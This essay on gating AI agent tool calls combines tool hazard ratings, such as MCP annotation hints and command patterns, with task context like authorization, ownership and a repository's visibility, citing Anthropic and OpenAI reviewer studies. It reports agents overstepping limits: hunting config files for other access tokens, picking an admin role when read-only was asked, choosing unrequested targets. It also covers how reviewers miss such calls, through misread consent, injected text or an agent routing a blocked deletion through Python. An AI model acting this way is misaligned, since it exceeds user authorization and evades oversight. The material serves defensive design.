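# Combining tool hazard with task context when gating AI agent actions

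## What a gate decides and what it has to go on

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. It takes in information, picks an action, receives the result, and repeats these steps until the task is done. It acts through tools, which may read a file, send an email, or run commands in a shell, a text interface for giving a computer instructions. A tool call is one request by the agent to run a tool with particular arguments. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that the model only outputs a structured request, while other software carries out the operation and the result is returned to the conversation.

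That other software is the agent harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes a coding agent's harness as the program that runs the model repeatedly, handles its tool calls and determines when the work is over. Because every tool call passes through the harness before it runs, the harness is also the natural place to enforce permissions, and the gate is the step where it does so.

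A gate can allow a call, block it, or ask a person to decide. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can set these verdicts in advance with allow, deny and ask rules. A call that matches a rule gets that rule's verdict at once, with some exceptions that Anthropic documents. In the product's "auto mode", a second model reviews most of the calls that the rules leave undecided.

Blocking an action doesn't have to end the task, since the harness can return the refusal to the agent with a reason. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Of these, 720 went to an automatic reviewer, which denied seven. The agent then found a safer way forward in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

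Asking a person to approve a doubtful call is safe only if they read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence of careless approval, but Anthropic also ran a direct test. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped one ordinary prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own code at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product, so a careful owner may well do better. Still, the decline suggests that needless questions not only interrupt users but also make their later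 answers less reliable.

### Hazard and risk

Safety regulators distinguish hazard from risk. The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm", and risk as a function of the level of the hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm. *Hazard and Risk*, from Ireland's workplace safety authority, the HSA, gives the example of water on the floor of a room, which is a slipping hazard to anyone who walks through. Putting a barrier across the entrance leaves the hazard unchanged but nearly eliminates the risk, because hardly anyone can now slip on the water.

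A tool hazard rating estimates how much harm a tool could do. Someone sets it in advance, without knowing what task the tool will be used for. Task context covers what is particular to a call: what the user asked for, the target, the data involved and the state of the system. It includes authorization, which is how far the user's own words cover this exact action on this exact target.

The OPSS definition of risk already includes the level of the hazard. A reviewer asked "how risky is this call?" will therefore consider the danger of the tool, even if a separate rating has already covered it. Asking only about the circumstances would avoid this overlap, though that question is harder to word.

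### Three calls

Three tool calls show why neither signal is enough. All three come from programming, and GitHub's *About repositories* and the GitHub glossary define the terms they use. A repository stores a project's files and the history of every change to them. A branch is a parallel version of the code inside the repository, where a programmer can try something without affecting the main version. Programmers usually work on a local copy, on their own machine. The remote is the copy on a shared server, and pushing sends saved changes from the local copy to the remote. Anyone on the internet can see a public repository, but only the owner and people the owner gives access to can see a private one.

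**Deleting a named local branch.** A user writes "delete my local branch login-test" and the agent issues the command through the shell. The shell can do almost anything the user could do at the keyboard, including wiping a disk, so an accurate hazard rating for it is high. A gate that used only that rating would block the call or ask about it. Either would be a nuisance, because the user has named both the action and the target, and the damage is limited to one branch on one machine. If the work existed nowhere else, it is lost, but the user asked for it to be deleted. Both of the commercial products allow for this. Trębacz and colleagues describe a reviewer that approves nominally risky actions when the user has explicitly asked for them, and Anthropic lets a direct and specific request override many of its blocks, though not the firmest ones.

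**Cleaning up old branches.** This case comes from an internal incident log, and the company recounts it in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete. Anthropic's grounds for blocking such a call are that the request was vague, that the action was destructive and irreversible, and that the user may have meant only the local branches. The tool is the same one that deleted login-test, so a single rating for the whole shell cannot tell the two calls apart. (A finer rating, with a separate entry for each command, would get some of the way.)

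Context alone is not enough either, because the decision depends on how strictly the reviewer reads it. Deleting old branches is clearly related to the request, so a reviewer who asks only whether the action serves the user's goal will allow it. Anthropic's classifier has to find that the user authorized the action, "not just an action related to the user's goal". Similarly, under the company's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force push, which overwrites the remote with the local version, but "force-push this branch" does. Such strictness would make no sense for an action as harmless as listing files. How exact the user's words must be depends on how much harm the action could do, so the gate also needs some measure of hazard.

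Suppose a user asks an agent to push finished work to a repository that may be private or public. Pushing is an everyday operation, and the user has asked for it, but if the repository is public and the code is confidential, the push publishes confidential code. Anthropic writes that the same push "can be routine or an exfiltration depending on where it lands", where exfiltration means moving data somewhere it should not go. The deciding fact is whether the repository is public. Neither the tool's description nor the user's request includes that fact, so a gate will have it only if someone has arranged to fetch it.

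Anthropic now has auto mode check whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted. When the classifier can't establish whether a repository is public or private, it assumes by default that the repository is private, unless the host and name, or earlier evidence it can read, indicate otherwise. Anthropic explains that unknown visibility is not by itself a reason to block a push. The classifier judges the content against its other rules, and some material, such as passwords and personal data, is barred even from private repositories. This default is defensible, since a gate that stopped every push of unknown visibility would stop a good deal of ordinary work, but it favours allowing pushes of confidential code when information about the repository is missing.

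### Why an agent attempts a dangerous call

Anthropic's threat model has four causes of dangerous actions:

- **Overeagerness.** The agent understands the user's goal and takes a step toward it that the user would not have approved. In one logged case an agent met an authentication error and began searching through configuration files for other access tokens.
- **Honest mistake.** The agent misjudges how far the effects of an action reach. It may take a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch for its own.
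- **Prompt injection.** An attacker plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and these divert the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
- **Misalignment.** The model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic reported that it did not see this in practice, and it tuned its classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes, for which it had real examples.

Anthropic's approach is to block the action in all four cases, so the gate does not have to work out which cause is behind a call. The tool hazard rating is the same whatever the cause, but the gate's reading of the context is more vulnerable to error because each cause corrupts a different part of the evidence. An overeager agent can cite a real request that almost covers the action. An agent that has made an honest mistake sincerely believes its incorrect account of the target. Injected text can look like an instruction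 from the user, and a misaligned model could write a persuasive justification for nearly anything.

For these reasons, Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's prose and the tools' output. As a result, the classifier lacks some relevant facts. If the user never mentioned a job number, for example, it cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. This is also part of the difficulty with the push, because when an agent runs a command to look up a repository's visibility, the result does not automatically reach the classifier.

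A gate that blocks dangerous-looking actions regardless of their cause can still miss harm from a model that is hiding its intent. The model may make a request that looks harmless, or do damage through actions the gate never reviews. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own reviewer.

### Two methods from engineering

Engineers were adjusting fixed ratings for circumstances long before AI agents existed. Human reliability analysis studies how people contribute to the risk of the systems they operate. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, trace it to studies of human error in aircraft weapons systems at Sandia National Laboratories in the 1950s. Methods for nuclear power followed in the 1970s. In the methods most relevant here, an analyst starts from a nominal error probability, which is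 the error rate to expect for a given type of task. The analyst then raises or lowers it for performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as stress, noise or a badly arranged control panel that change the chance of a mistake. A gate that starts from a tool hazard rating and adjusts it for the task follows the same steps, but its starting value measures how much harm is possible rather than how likely an error is.

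Chemical companies developed layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s to estimate how often an accident would get past every safeguard. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a book from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, places the method between a qualitative review of hazards and a full, expensive calculation of risk. The analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates roughly how often its starting event occurs, and then gives credit for the safeguards. Only independent protection layers earn credit, meaning safeguards that work whatever caused the event and whether or not the other safeguards fail. Circumstances can enter as conditional modifiers, such as the probability that someone is nearby when a gas escapes, which the book describes as "not intertwined with the scenario itself". LOPA is useful to a gate designer mainly because it requires the analyst to decide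 where each fact belongs and to check that the same fact has not already earned credit under another name.

### Errors, and two faults that produce them

Two rates describe how well a gate performs. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. A stricter gate usually lowers the first and raises the second. The two rates can't be compared directly because they are shares of different totals. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, ten thousand harmless calls produce forty needless blocks, and if there were only one dangerous call alongside them, nearly everything the gate blocked would be harmless. Calls that go to a person fit neither rate well. Given how Anthropic's testers behaved, counting a dangerous call as stopped merely because someone saw a prompt would probably overstate the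 gate's performance.

Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or about nine. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent for that particular action. The sample is small, but it suggests that authorization is harder to judge than hazard.

Other errors come from double counting, where one fact enters through both ratings and moves the result twice. For example, the shell may have a high hazard rating partly because deletions are hard to undo, and the reviewer of the task may then mark the call up again because deleting login-test is hard to undo. The gate may then block a deletion that the user plainly asked for, which is a false positive. Counting a reassuring fact twice can have the opposite effect. If a tool has a low hazard rating because it runs in a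 sandbox (a closed-off area that limits what it can touch), and the reviewer also marks the call down because of the sandbox, a dangerous call may get through.

The opposite fault is to leave a danger out of both ratings, which can easily happen with the push. Whoever rates the tool marks pushing as routine and leaves the destination to the reviewer of the task. The reviewer sees that the user asked for a push and marks the call as authorized. Each judgment is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent publish confidential code. A better formula for combining the ratings would not have prevented this, because neither rating reflected that the repository was public.

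## Rating the tool before the task is known

The push of confidential code got through partly because the person who rated the tool made an assumption about the destination and didn't write it down. Every fixed rating involves such assumptions. It helps to ask the same questions about every tool and keep the answers where the task's reviewer can find them.

### The rating procedure

The rater starts by listing everything the tool can change, given all the arguments it accepts and the permissions it runs with. A database tool that logs in with a read-only account can do far less damage than the same tool with an administrator's account. For each change, the rater asks whether anyone could undo it and whether a second identical call would do further harm. A repeated payment takes the money twice, but deleting the same file again usually does nothing. The rater also asks whether the tool can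 send data to outside systems or bring in text from them that an attacker may have written.

A tool's hazard rating should reflect its worst credible effect rather than its typical use, because the gate exists for unusual calls. One workable rule is to count any harm the tool could do while working as designed, whatever arguments a mistaken or hijacked agent gives it, and to leave out harm that would also require an unrelated fault, such as a disk failure at the same moment. On a simple three-level scale, a tool is low hazard if its worst credible effect is easy to reverse, medium if it could do lasting harm to the user's own work, and high if it could do lasting harm to other people or shared systems, or expose confidential data.

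The last step is to write down every assumption about use that went into the rating. Claude Code, for example, lets the agent edit project files without a classifier check, and Anthropic justifies this on the grounds that users can review the edits through version control. That holds only for files that version control tracks, not for a folder of untracked notes or a project with no repository. Once the assumption is recorded, the harness can check that it holds before relying on the rating. A useful entry gives the assumption, the rating that would apply without it, and who or what should check it. The record also lets the task's reviewer see which facts have already affected the rating.

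### The four hints in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has the nearest thing to a common format for such ratings. MCP is a standard through which separate programs, called servers, offer tools to AI agents. A server sends the harness (called the "client" in MCP) a definition of each tool, with its name, a description and the arguments it accepts. Since March 2025, the definition can also include annotations. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, traces them to a change by the developer Basil Hosmer. Four of the annotations are true-or-false hints about the tool's behaviour. A March 2026 post on the MCP blog gives their default values and an example of what a client might do with each.

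| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do when true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, rather than only add | True | Show a warning before running it |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
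| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True | Check the output for untrusted content and flag that the call crosses a trust boundary |

None of these hints records whether anyone can undo the change. "Destructive" contrasts with "additive", which is a different distinction. Overwriting a file that has a backup is destructive but easy to reverse, while sending an email is additive but often impossible to undo. A gate that warned only about destructive tools would give no warning before an irreversible disclosure.

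Idempotency also doesn't make a tool safe. The documentation for Nuxt, a web framework, includes a tool that deletes a user account. It marks the tool as destructive, and also as idempotent because deleting the same user twice has no additional effect. The idempotency hint is a reason to allow a retry when a connection drops, but it is irrelevant to whether the first call should run.

The meaning of the open-world hint depends on where the tool runs. On one server "external" may mean anything beyond the local machine, and on another anything beyond the company's network. The hint also covers both data going out and content coming in, which call for different precautions. WebMCP, a related standard for browsers, has a hint just for incoming content, which Puppeteer's *WebMCPAnnotation interface* defines as marking output that may contain untrusted material.

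Two people could easily fill in the hints differently, so written criteria are valuable. olaservo (2026), a contributor to MCP, published a set for the tools on one of the project's own example servers. A tool is read-only if it only returns data and has no side effects. Toggles are not idempotent, and neither are tools that create tasks or interact with the user. Only tools that contact external systems, for instance to fetch a web address, are open-world. All the tools count as non-destructive because none of them deletes or overwrites external data. A tool that overwrote the server's own data would also count as non-destructive under this criterion, so the record should state the assumption that only external data matters.

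### Missing hints and untrusted hints

If a tool has no annotations, a client should presume that it can modify and destroy things, that repeating a call may do more harm, and that it reaches outside systems. This default is cautious because an unnecessary check is much less harmful than the irreversible damage a dangerous tool can do when it is treated as harmless. It also gives developers a reason to annotate harmless tools, because users see fewer prompts when the hints are accurate.

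According to the Model Context Protocol blog, many servers ship without annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. A strict client connected to such servers will often prompt the user for approval, and Anthropic's paid testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they saw more prompts. The presumption is still right, but it works best when someone on the client's side rates the commonly used tools rather than leaving them at the default.

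Even when a tool has hints, a client may not be able to trust them. During the MCP developers' review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, said the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. As a compromise, every annotation is officially a hint, and each client decides how much weight to give it. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The reference page for the C# version, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, has the stricter wording that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted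 servers.

Hosmer's position is stronger on safety. Anyone who runs a malicious server can label a file-deleting tool as read-only to avoid a check. Hints from an untrusted server that a tool is dangerous are more believable, but they add nothing because the defaults already assume the worst on all four counts. So an untrusted server's tool should keep the default rating whatever its annotations are.

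Spahr-Summers's question has a better answer when the client has an independent reason to trust the server. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can reasonably let their annotations decide which calls need approval. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, most clients don't make this distinction and trust any server the user has installed. Installation is weak evidence, since a person can want what a server offers without knowing whether its annotations are accurate. Even an honest annotation only describes the tool, and the blog recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee.

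Ratings also go out of date. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's tools to change over time. If a server has declared that it can send notices of such changes, the specification recommends, but does not require, that it send them. A careful harness would keep a copy of each definition it has rated and return the tool to the default rating if the definition changes. This wouldn't detect a change to the code behind a remote server's tool if the operator left the definition alone, which is one more reason to rely on hints only from servers whose operators the user trusts.

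### Proposals for new annotations

By March 2026 MCP's contributors had filed five proposals for new annotations or closely related features. The most substantial, on trust and sensitivity, came from GitHub and OpenAI staff who had found gaps while using MCP in production. It would let servers mark data as sensitive or private, and the marks would stay with the data as the agent passed it between tools. An experimental implementation by kapil8811, in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, also covers the data's source and destination, and how severe the outcome could be. Labels like these would help with the push, where the danger depends on both the code and its destination. The other four proposals were a broad set of annotations for governance and user interfaces, and three single hints, one each for unsafe output, secrets and trust.

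The maintainers have deliberately kept the list short. One of them, Jonathan Hefner, objected that an early draft of the governance proposal didn't make clear how a client would behave differently with the new annotations. The same test is good for a private rating scheme, since a factor that never changes a decision only makes the ratings harder to maintain. Among MCP users, developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmation prompts as friction and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want more annotations.

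None of these proposals appears to have entered the standard by the end of 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to the tool annotations in the July release. The protocol's list of accepted and final proposals, which has entries as late as October, includes none of the five. The protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a discussion group in April, listed the trust and governance proposals as drafts, meaning that they had sponsors but were still under informal review. The three single-hint proposals had no sponsors in March. Under the protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, maintainers close a proposal after 180 days without a sponsor, though its supporters can revive it later.

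The protocol's next release is due on 30 March 2027. The only work on annotations listed in its roadmap, updated on 16 November (Model Context Protocol, 2026), concerns labels for content, such as its intended audience, and the maintainers are considering dropping those labels. Work outside the roadmap could still be included, but anyone building a gate now should plan on having four hints. An organisation that runs both the server and the client can add its own fields to a tool's metadata, but other clients will not read them.

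### Shells and code interpreters

Accurate hints for a shell would mark it as destructive, open-world, not read-only, and not idempotent. A client already assumes these values for a tool with no annotations, so annotating a shell correctly adds no information. The same is true of a Python interpreter. Since one rating for the whole shell doesn't distinguish a routine deletion from a dangerous one, the gate has to rate a smaller unit than the tool.

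One remedy is to rate command patterns. The harness compares the text of a command with a list, which might rate a code formatter as low hazard and a recursive delete as high. This is fast, and anyone can read the list. It works as long as the pattern limits what the command can do. When a user switches on auto mode, Claude Code drops existing permission rules that let the agent run arbitrary code, including blanket shell access, wildcards for interpreters such as Python, and the "run" commands of package managers. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run code formatters. Anthropic acknowledges that any such list will be incomplete.

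Patterns can be misleading in Git, the version-control program behind the three example calls. Git treats deleting a remote branch as a kind of push, so a rule that allows every command beginning with "git push" covers ordinary uploads, forced overwrites and remote deletions. A single letter can also matter, since the option -d deletes a local branch only if its work has been merged elsewhere, while -D deletes it regardless.

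Another remedy is to rate the tool again once its arguments are known. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) gives the example of a tool called manage_files, which has to be labelled destructive because one of its actions deletes files, even though another only reads them. This label causes needless confirmation dialogs and may lead models to avoid the tool. Under the proposal, the client would send the server the intended arguments before making the call, and the server would return a tool definition with hints for that use, such as read-only for a request to read a file. The proposal gained a sponsor and became a draft in February 2026, but it was not among the accepted proposals in October.

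This approach suits a tool with few actions. It is much less useful for a shell, whose argument can be an entire program, because the server would have to work out what the program does. It also depends on the server being honest, as the fixed hints do. A designer who controls the tools may find it simpler to split manage_files into one tool that reads and another that deletes. Each can then have an accurate fixed rating, though the model will have more tools to choose from.

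The most thorough remedy is to judge the command that will finally run. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge an action by its real effect instead of its surface text. The classifier treats a chain of commands as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents, and if a Python program assembles a shell command, the classifier evaluates the assembled command. This catches dangerous operations inside harmless-looking wrappers, which simple pattern matching would miss.

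However, the classifier can evaluate a script only if the agent wrote it through a tool call. It has no record of the contents of a script that was already in the repository or that a program downloads while running, and it does not receive the output when the agent reads a file. Judging assembled commands also relies on a model's judgment of each call, which is much less predictable than a fixed rating. A sensible approach is to rate a few narrow commands by pattern, tools with a fixed set of actions by their arguments, and everything else by the assembled command. If the gate cannot determine what a command will do, the command should keep the shell's own high rating.

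### How far to rely on a fixed rating

A fixed rating has advantages. It doesn't change between calls, so users can learn what to expect, and an auditor can read the whole list of ratings before the agent does anything. The agent can't persuade the rater to lower a rating, because the rater finished before the session began. Persuasion is a practical concern for reviewers that judge each call. When Anthropic let its classifier read the agent's messages and the tools' output, the classifier did worse on the test of overeager actions. The company suspects that the longer transcript was harder to read and gave the agent's framing more influence.

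The same experiments show the limits of judging danger without considering the task. Anthropic also tried a version that saw only the tool calls, not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version but blocked things that users had clearly asked for. It used a model to judge each call rather than a table of fixed ratings, and Anthropic does not give its error rates. Still, the result fits the login-test case, where a gate with only a fixed rating would get in the user's way.

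A more basic objection, which has some merit, is that a rating set in advance can't be fully accurate because hazard depends on use. A tool that searches email is more dangerous in a session that also has a way to send data out. The worst-case approach also overstates the hazard of nearly every call to a broad tool. SamMorrowDrums describes a similar problem with access rights on GitHub's MCP server, where a tool must request access to all of a user's repositories even if the user only wants it to read public ones.

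The objection is strongest against broad tools, and splitting a tool or rating its commands separately answers much of it. The rest of the objection is a reason to treat the rating as a starting point and to state the conditions under which it holds. Even if an agent cannot argue for a lower rating, it may be able to avoid the rating by using another tool. If the tool for deleting files has a high rating but a rule allows any Python script, the agent can delete the files from Python. Different ways of producing the same effect therefore need consistent ratings.

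### Rating the tools in the three calls

All three example calls could go through the shell, which is high hazard. Rating the individual Git commands separates them.

| Command | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open-world | Worst credible effect | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a local branch | No | Yes | Yes | No | The user loses work that exists nowhere else | Medium |
| Delete branches on the remote | No | Yes | Only if it names them | Yes | Colleagues lose their work | High |
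| Push new work to a remote | No | No | Yes | Yes | Confidential code becomes public | High |

The rating for the local branch is based on the assumption that the branch holds only the user's own work and that the command deletes nothing else. The user's request to delete login-test does not lower this rating, because that request is part of the task context.

Repeating a command that deletes remote branches by name normally has no further effect. But the agent told to clean up old branches used a pattern, and repeating such a command could delete matching branches that colleagues had created in the meantime.

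Pushing has a high rating because it can disclose code, and nobody can reliably reverse that once strangers have copied it. The hints alone make pushing look comparatively mild, since it adds to the remote and destroys nothing. A team that pushes all day will find the high rating impractical. It could instead give the agent a narrower tool that pushes only new work, only to one private repository, and only to a branch that isn't deployed automatically. That tool could reasonably have a low rating, because colleagues can reverse an unwanted change. The record would have to state that the repository is private and that everyone with access is allowed to see the code. The harness should check that the repository is private at each push, because the owner can make it public at any time.

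## Judging the task: authorization, target and surroundings

The ratings for the three Git commands don't account for some important facts. Deleting remote branches is rated high hazard whether the branches belong to the user or to a colleague, and pushing is rated high hazard whether the repository is public or private. A reviewer, usually a model, has to establish such facts when the agent makes the tool call, and the harness can fetch some of them for it.

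### Seven factors to judge

A call is wrong if the user would not have wanted it had they known what it would do. Some facts about a call affect how likely it is to be wrong, some affect how much the user or others would lose if it were, and some affect both.

| Factor | What to ask | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Do the user's words cover this action on this target? | Chance that the call is wrong |
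| Source of the parameters | Did the user supply the names, paths and options, or did the agent choose them? | Chance that the call is wrong |
| Ownership | Does the target belong to the user, to someone else or to a group? | Both |
| Destination | Where would data go, and who could read it there? | Both |
| Environment | Is the target in production, where real users depend on it, or is it scratch material that nobody needs? | Mainly the size of the loss |
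| Sensitivity | Does the call touch passwords, personal data or confidential material? | Size of the loss |
| State at stake | What would the call destroy that exists nowhere else? | Size of the loss |

Authorization and the source of the parameters affect how likely a call is to be wrong but not the size of the loss, since losing a database does the same damage whoever chose its name. Ownership of the target affects both. An agent that is about to delete a colleague's branch has probably picked the wrong one, and the loss would fall on someone who never agreed to it. The destination of data also affects both. In one incident that Anthropic logged, an agent prepared to post a script on a code-sharing site to share it for debugging. The user had not asked for that, which made the call more likely to be wrong, and posting the script could have exposed confidential material.

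Sorting the factors this way is useful because the two kinds of problem have different remedies. The gate can often resolve doubt about what the user wanted by asking a question, and it can reduce a large potential loss without asking anyone, for instance by requiring a backup first. The factors that change the chance of a wrong call are the closest equivalent to performance shaping factors in human reliability analysis.

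Some experimental evidence supports treating the two separately. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 routine operations jobs, such as deleting stale branches or silencing an alert, with 32 wordings of each. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether they placed the work on a contained system or a shared production one. No gate checked the agents' actions. Among runs in which an agent acted, 9.6% touched a wrong target when the wording identified the target exactly, compared with 75.1% when the description of the target was vaguest. Vagueness about the action had a weaker effect, raising the rate from 31.9% to 50.4%.

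Agents were almost as likely to act on production systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%), and they touched wrong targets about equally often in both. The models were fairly small, and stronger models may be more careful. But designers of a gate should not assume that an agent that goes ahead has weighed the possible damage. The agents were better at noticing a missing target, and they asked the user more questions as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target, unlike a dangerous setting, gives the agent something definite to ask about.

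The environment can also affect the chance of error. In the same experiment, agents exceeded the authorized scope in 60% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77% on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with at most 38% on the other kinds of work. Those two areas rely on shared mechanisms such as routing rules and quotas, where a change for one service can alter others. A shared target is therefore a reason to check again whether the call does more than the user asked.

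A reviewer can't work out most of these facts from the command, so someone has to write them down. Anthropic lets an organisation list its trusted repositories and domains, where it keeps sensitive data, who may receive that data, and which systems count as production. Until someone fills in the production list, the classifier relies on broad clues, such as "prod" in a server's name. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it would miss a production database called "orders" and might flag a harmless test copy called "prod-backup-test".

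### Reading consent

Under Anthropic's rule, anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. To apply the rule, a reviewer can split a call into its action, target, extent and any destination, then look for words from the user that authorize each one.

In Anthropic's log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent queried the computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorized a cancellation, but the agent had chosen the target itself, and it could have been someone else's job. In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Anthropic reports that the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked that call because the role went far beyond the request.

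Taken literally, the rule would stop nearly all work, because an agent chooses most of the details of most calls. It works in practice because the classifier first checks a call against a list of dangerous actions, then against a list of exceptions, and only then considers what the user intended. An agent can name a temporary file itself, for example, because that isn't on the list of dangerous actions.

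The user's wording also matters. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction to go ahead. When one agent delegates work to a second, the first agent's instruction appears where the user's message normally would, so everything the second agent does can look authorized. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for.

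Even with this rule, most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from the classifier misreading consent rather than overlooking the danger. In one pattern, it took a vague request as permission for a specific action, such as accepting "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which proposes changes for others to review) as permission for a force push. In another, it treated a user's earlier approval of a similar action as still in force. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

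According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a Codex user who overrides a denial approves only that exact action, for one retry, and the reviewer still checks the retry. This doesn't help when the user's original request is vague. Requiring the reviewer to quote the user's words supporting each part of the call might make unsupported parts easier to spot, but the reviewer would still have to judge whether "clean up" includes overwriting history.

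### When the user never stated the limit

Sometimes the user has a limit in mind but hasn't stated it. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by running the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had designed the tasks for *Measuring the Permission Gate*, deliberately making the user's goal clear and leaving the limits of the target vague.

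The agents proposed 143 actions that the benchmark's answer key marked as out of bounds. For 132 of these, neither the request nor any tool output contained the rule that the action broke. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. A careful human reviewer with the same information could easily have approved the same deletion.

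Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request giving the permitted environment, owner and component, and had each product's reviewer judge the recorded actions again. The share of out-of-bounds actions that the reviewers approved fell from 67–92%, depending on the product, to 8–26%. The share of permitted actions that they blocked also fell, from 10–42% to 2–3%. When the agents repeated the tasks from the beginning with the added sentences, they proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 runs.

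These gains are probably close to the best case, because the researchers wrote the sentences using the answer key, and real users will leave things out. Standing instructions can supply some of the missing details. Claude Code and its classifier both read a project file called CLAUDE.md, so a line such as "delete only branches you created" would guide the agent and the classifier.

A stronger reviewing model is a poor substitute for a stated limit. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising what users intended, but no model can reliably infer a restriction that nobody wrote down. When Yang and colleagues sent the original requests to stronger models, misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. Misses fell for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to give a full judgment, which Claude Code treats as a block.

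Stating the limit doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will enforce it. Codex's reviewer rates both authorization and risk. In one run with the added sentences, it rated 76 of 84 out-of-bounds actions as poorly authorized. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it also rated high risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium risk. In 15 of the 16 approvals, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, narrow or small.

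OpenAI (2026) describes a reviewer that can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk actions with enough user authorization, so weak authorization alone is not meant to block an action. That makes sense when the user hasn't mentioned the action, but much less sense when the action goes beyond a limit the user has set. A reviewer should therefore record whether the user's words allow the action, leave it open or rule it out, because a single scale from weak to strong authorization blurs the difference between silence and a prohibition.

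### What the reviewer should see

Anthropic hides the agent's prose and the tool outputs from its classifier so that neither the agent nor outsiders can use that text to cause a bad decision. The company argues that the classifier rarely needs the outputs, because sending credentials to an outside address, for example, is wrong whatever led the agent to do it.

A reviewer that can't read tool outputs loses facts it may need. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier query. Yang and colleagues measured this effect by running a common review procedure on nine models. Even with the limits stated, the models missed 60% of the out-of-bounds job cancellations when they couldn't read tool outputs and 4% when they could.

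OpenAI gives its reviewer more context, normally including the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. With this context, it can trace a job number back to the query that produced it and see who owns the job.

A fuller view also exposes the reviewer to the agent's own account of events and to text from outside sources, either of which may mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands without the user's approval. They don't attribute those cases to the fuller view, so this is only weak evidence against it. Anthropic's classifier did worse when the company tried giving it a fuller view, which is more direct evidence, though it comes from a single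 product.

Read-only checks avoid part of this trade-off. The reviewer gets the fact from the system itself instead of relying on the agent's description. The harness can also run the check and pass on only the answer. Anthropic does this with Git. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the classifier receives the repository's current status, which shows what the command would discard.

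Fetching a short list of facts in this way seems best for most gates. The list could include the target's owner, its environment and, for a push, the repository's visibility. Where possible, the harness should pass a value from a fixed set, such as "public", "private" or "unknown", because even a branch name is free text that someone else may have written. The reviewer should treat "unknown" as missing evidence, not as a sign that the action is safe.

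### When more context helps

The clearest product evidence comes from a two-week project in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic dangerous actions. Apollo shared some of the cases the classifier missed with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it information about repository visibility and Git state, along with rules for handling data. Apollo tested it again, partly on cases Anthropic never had access to. Across all the cases, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

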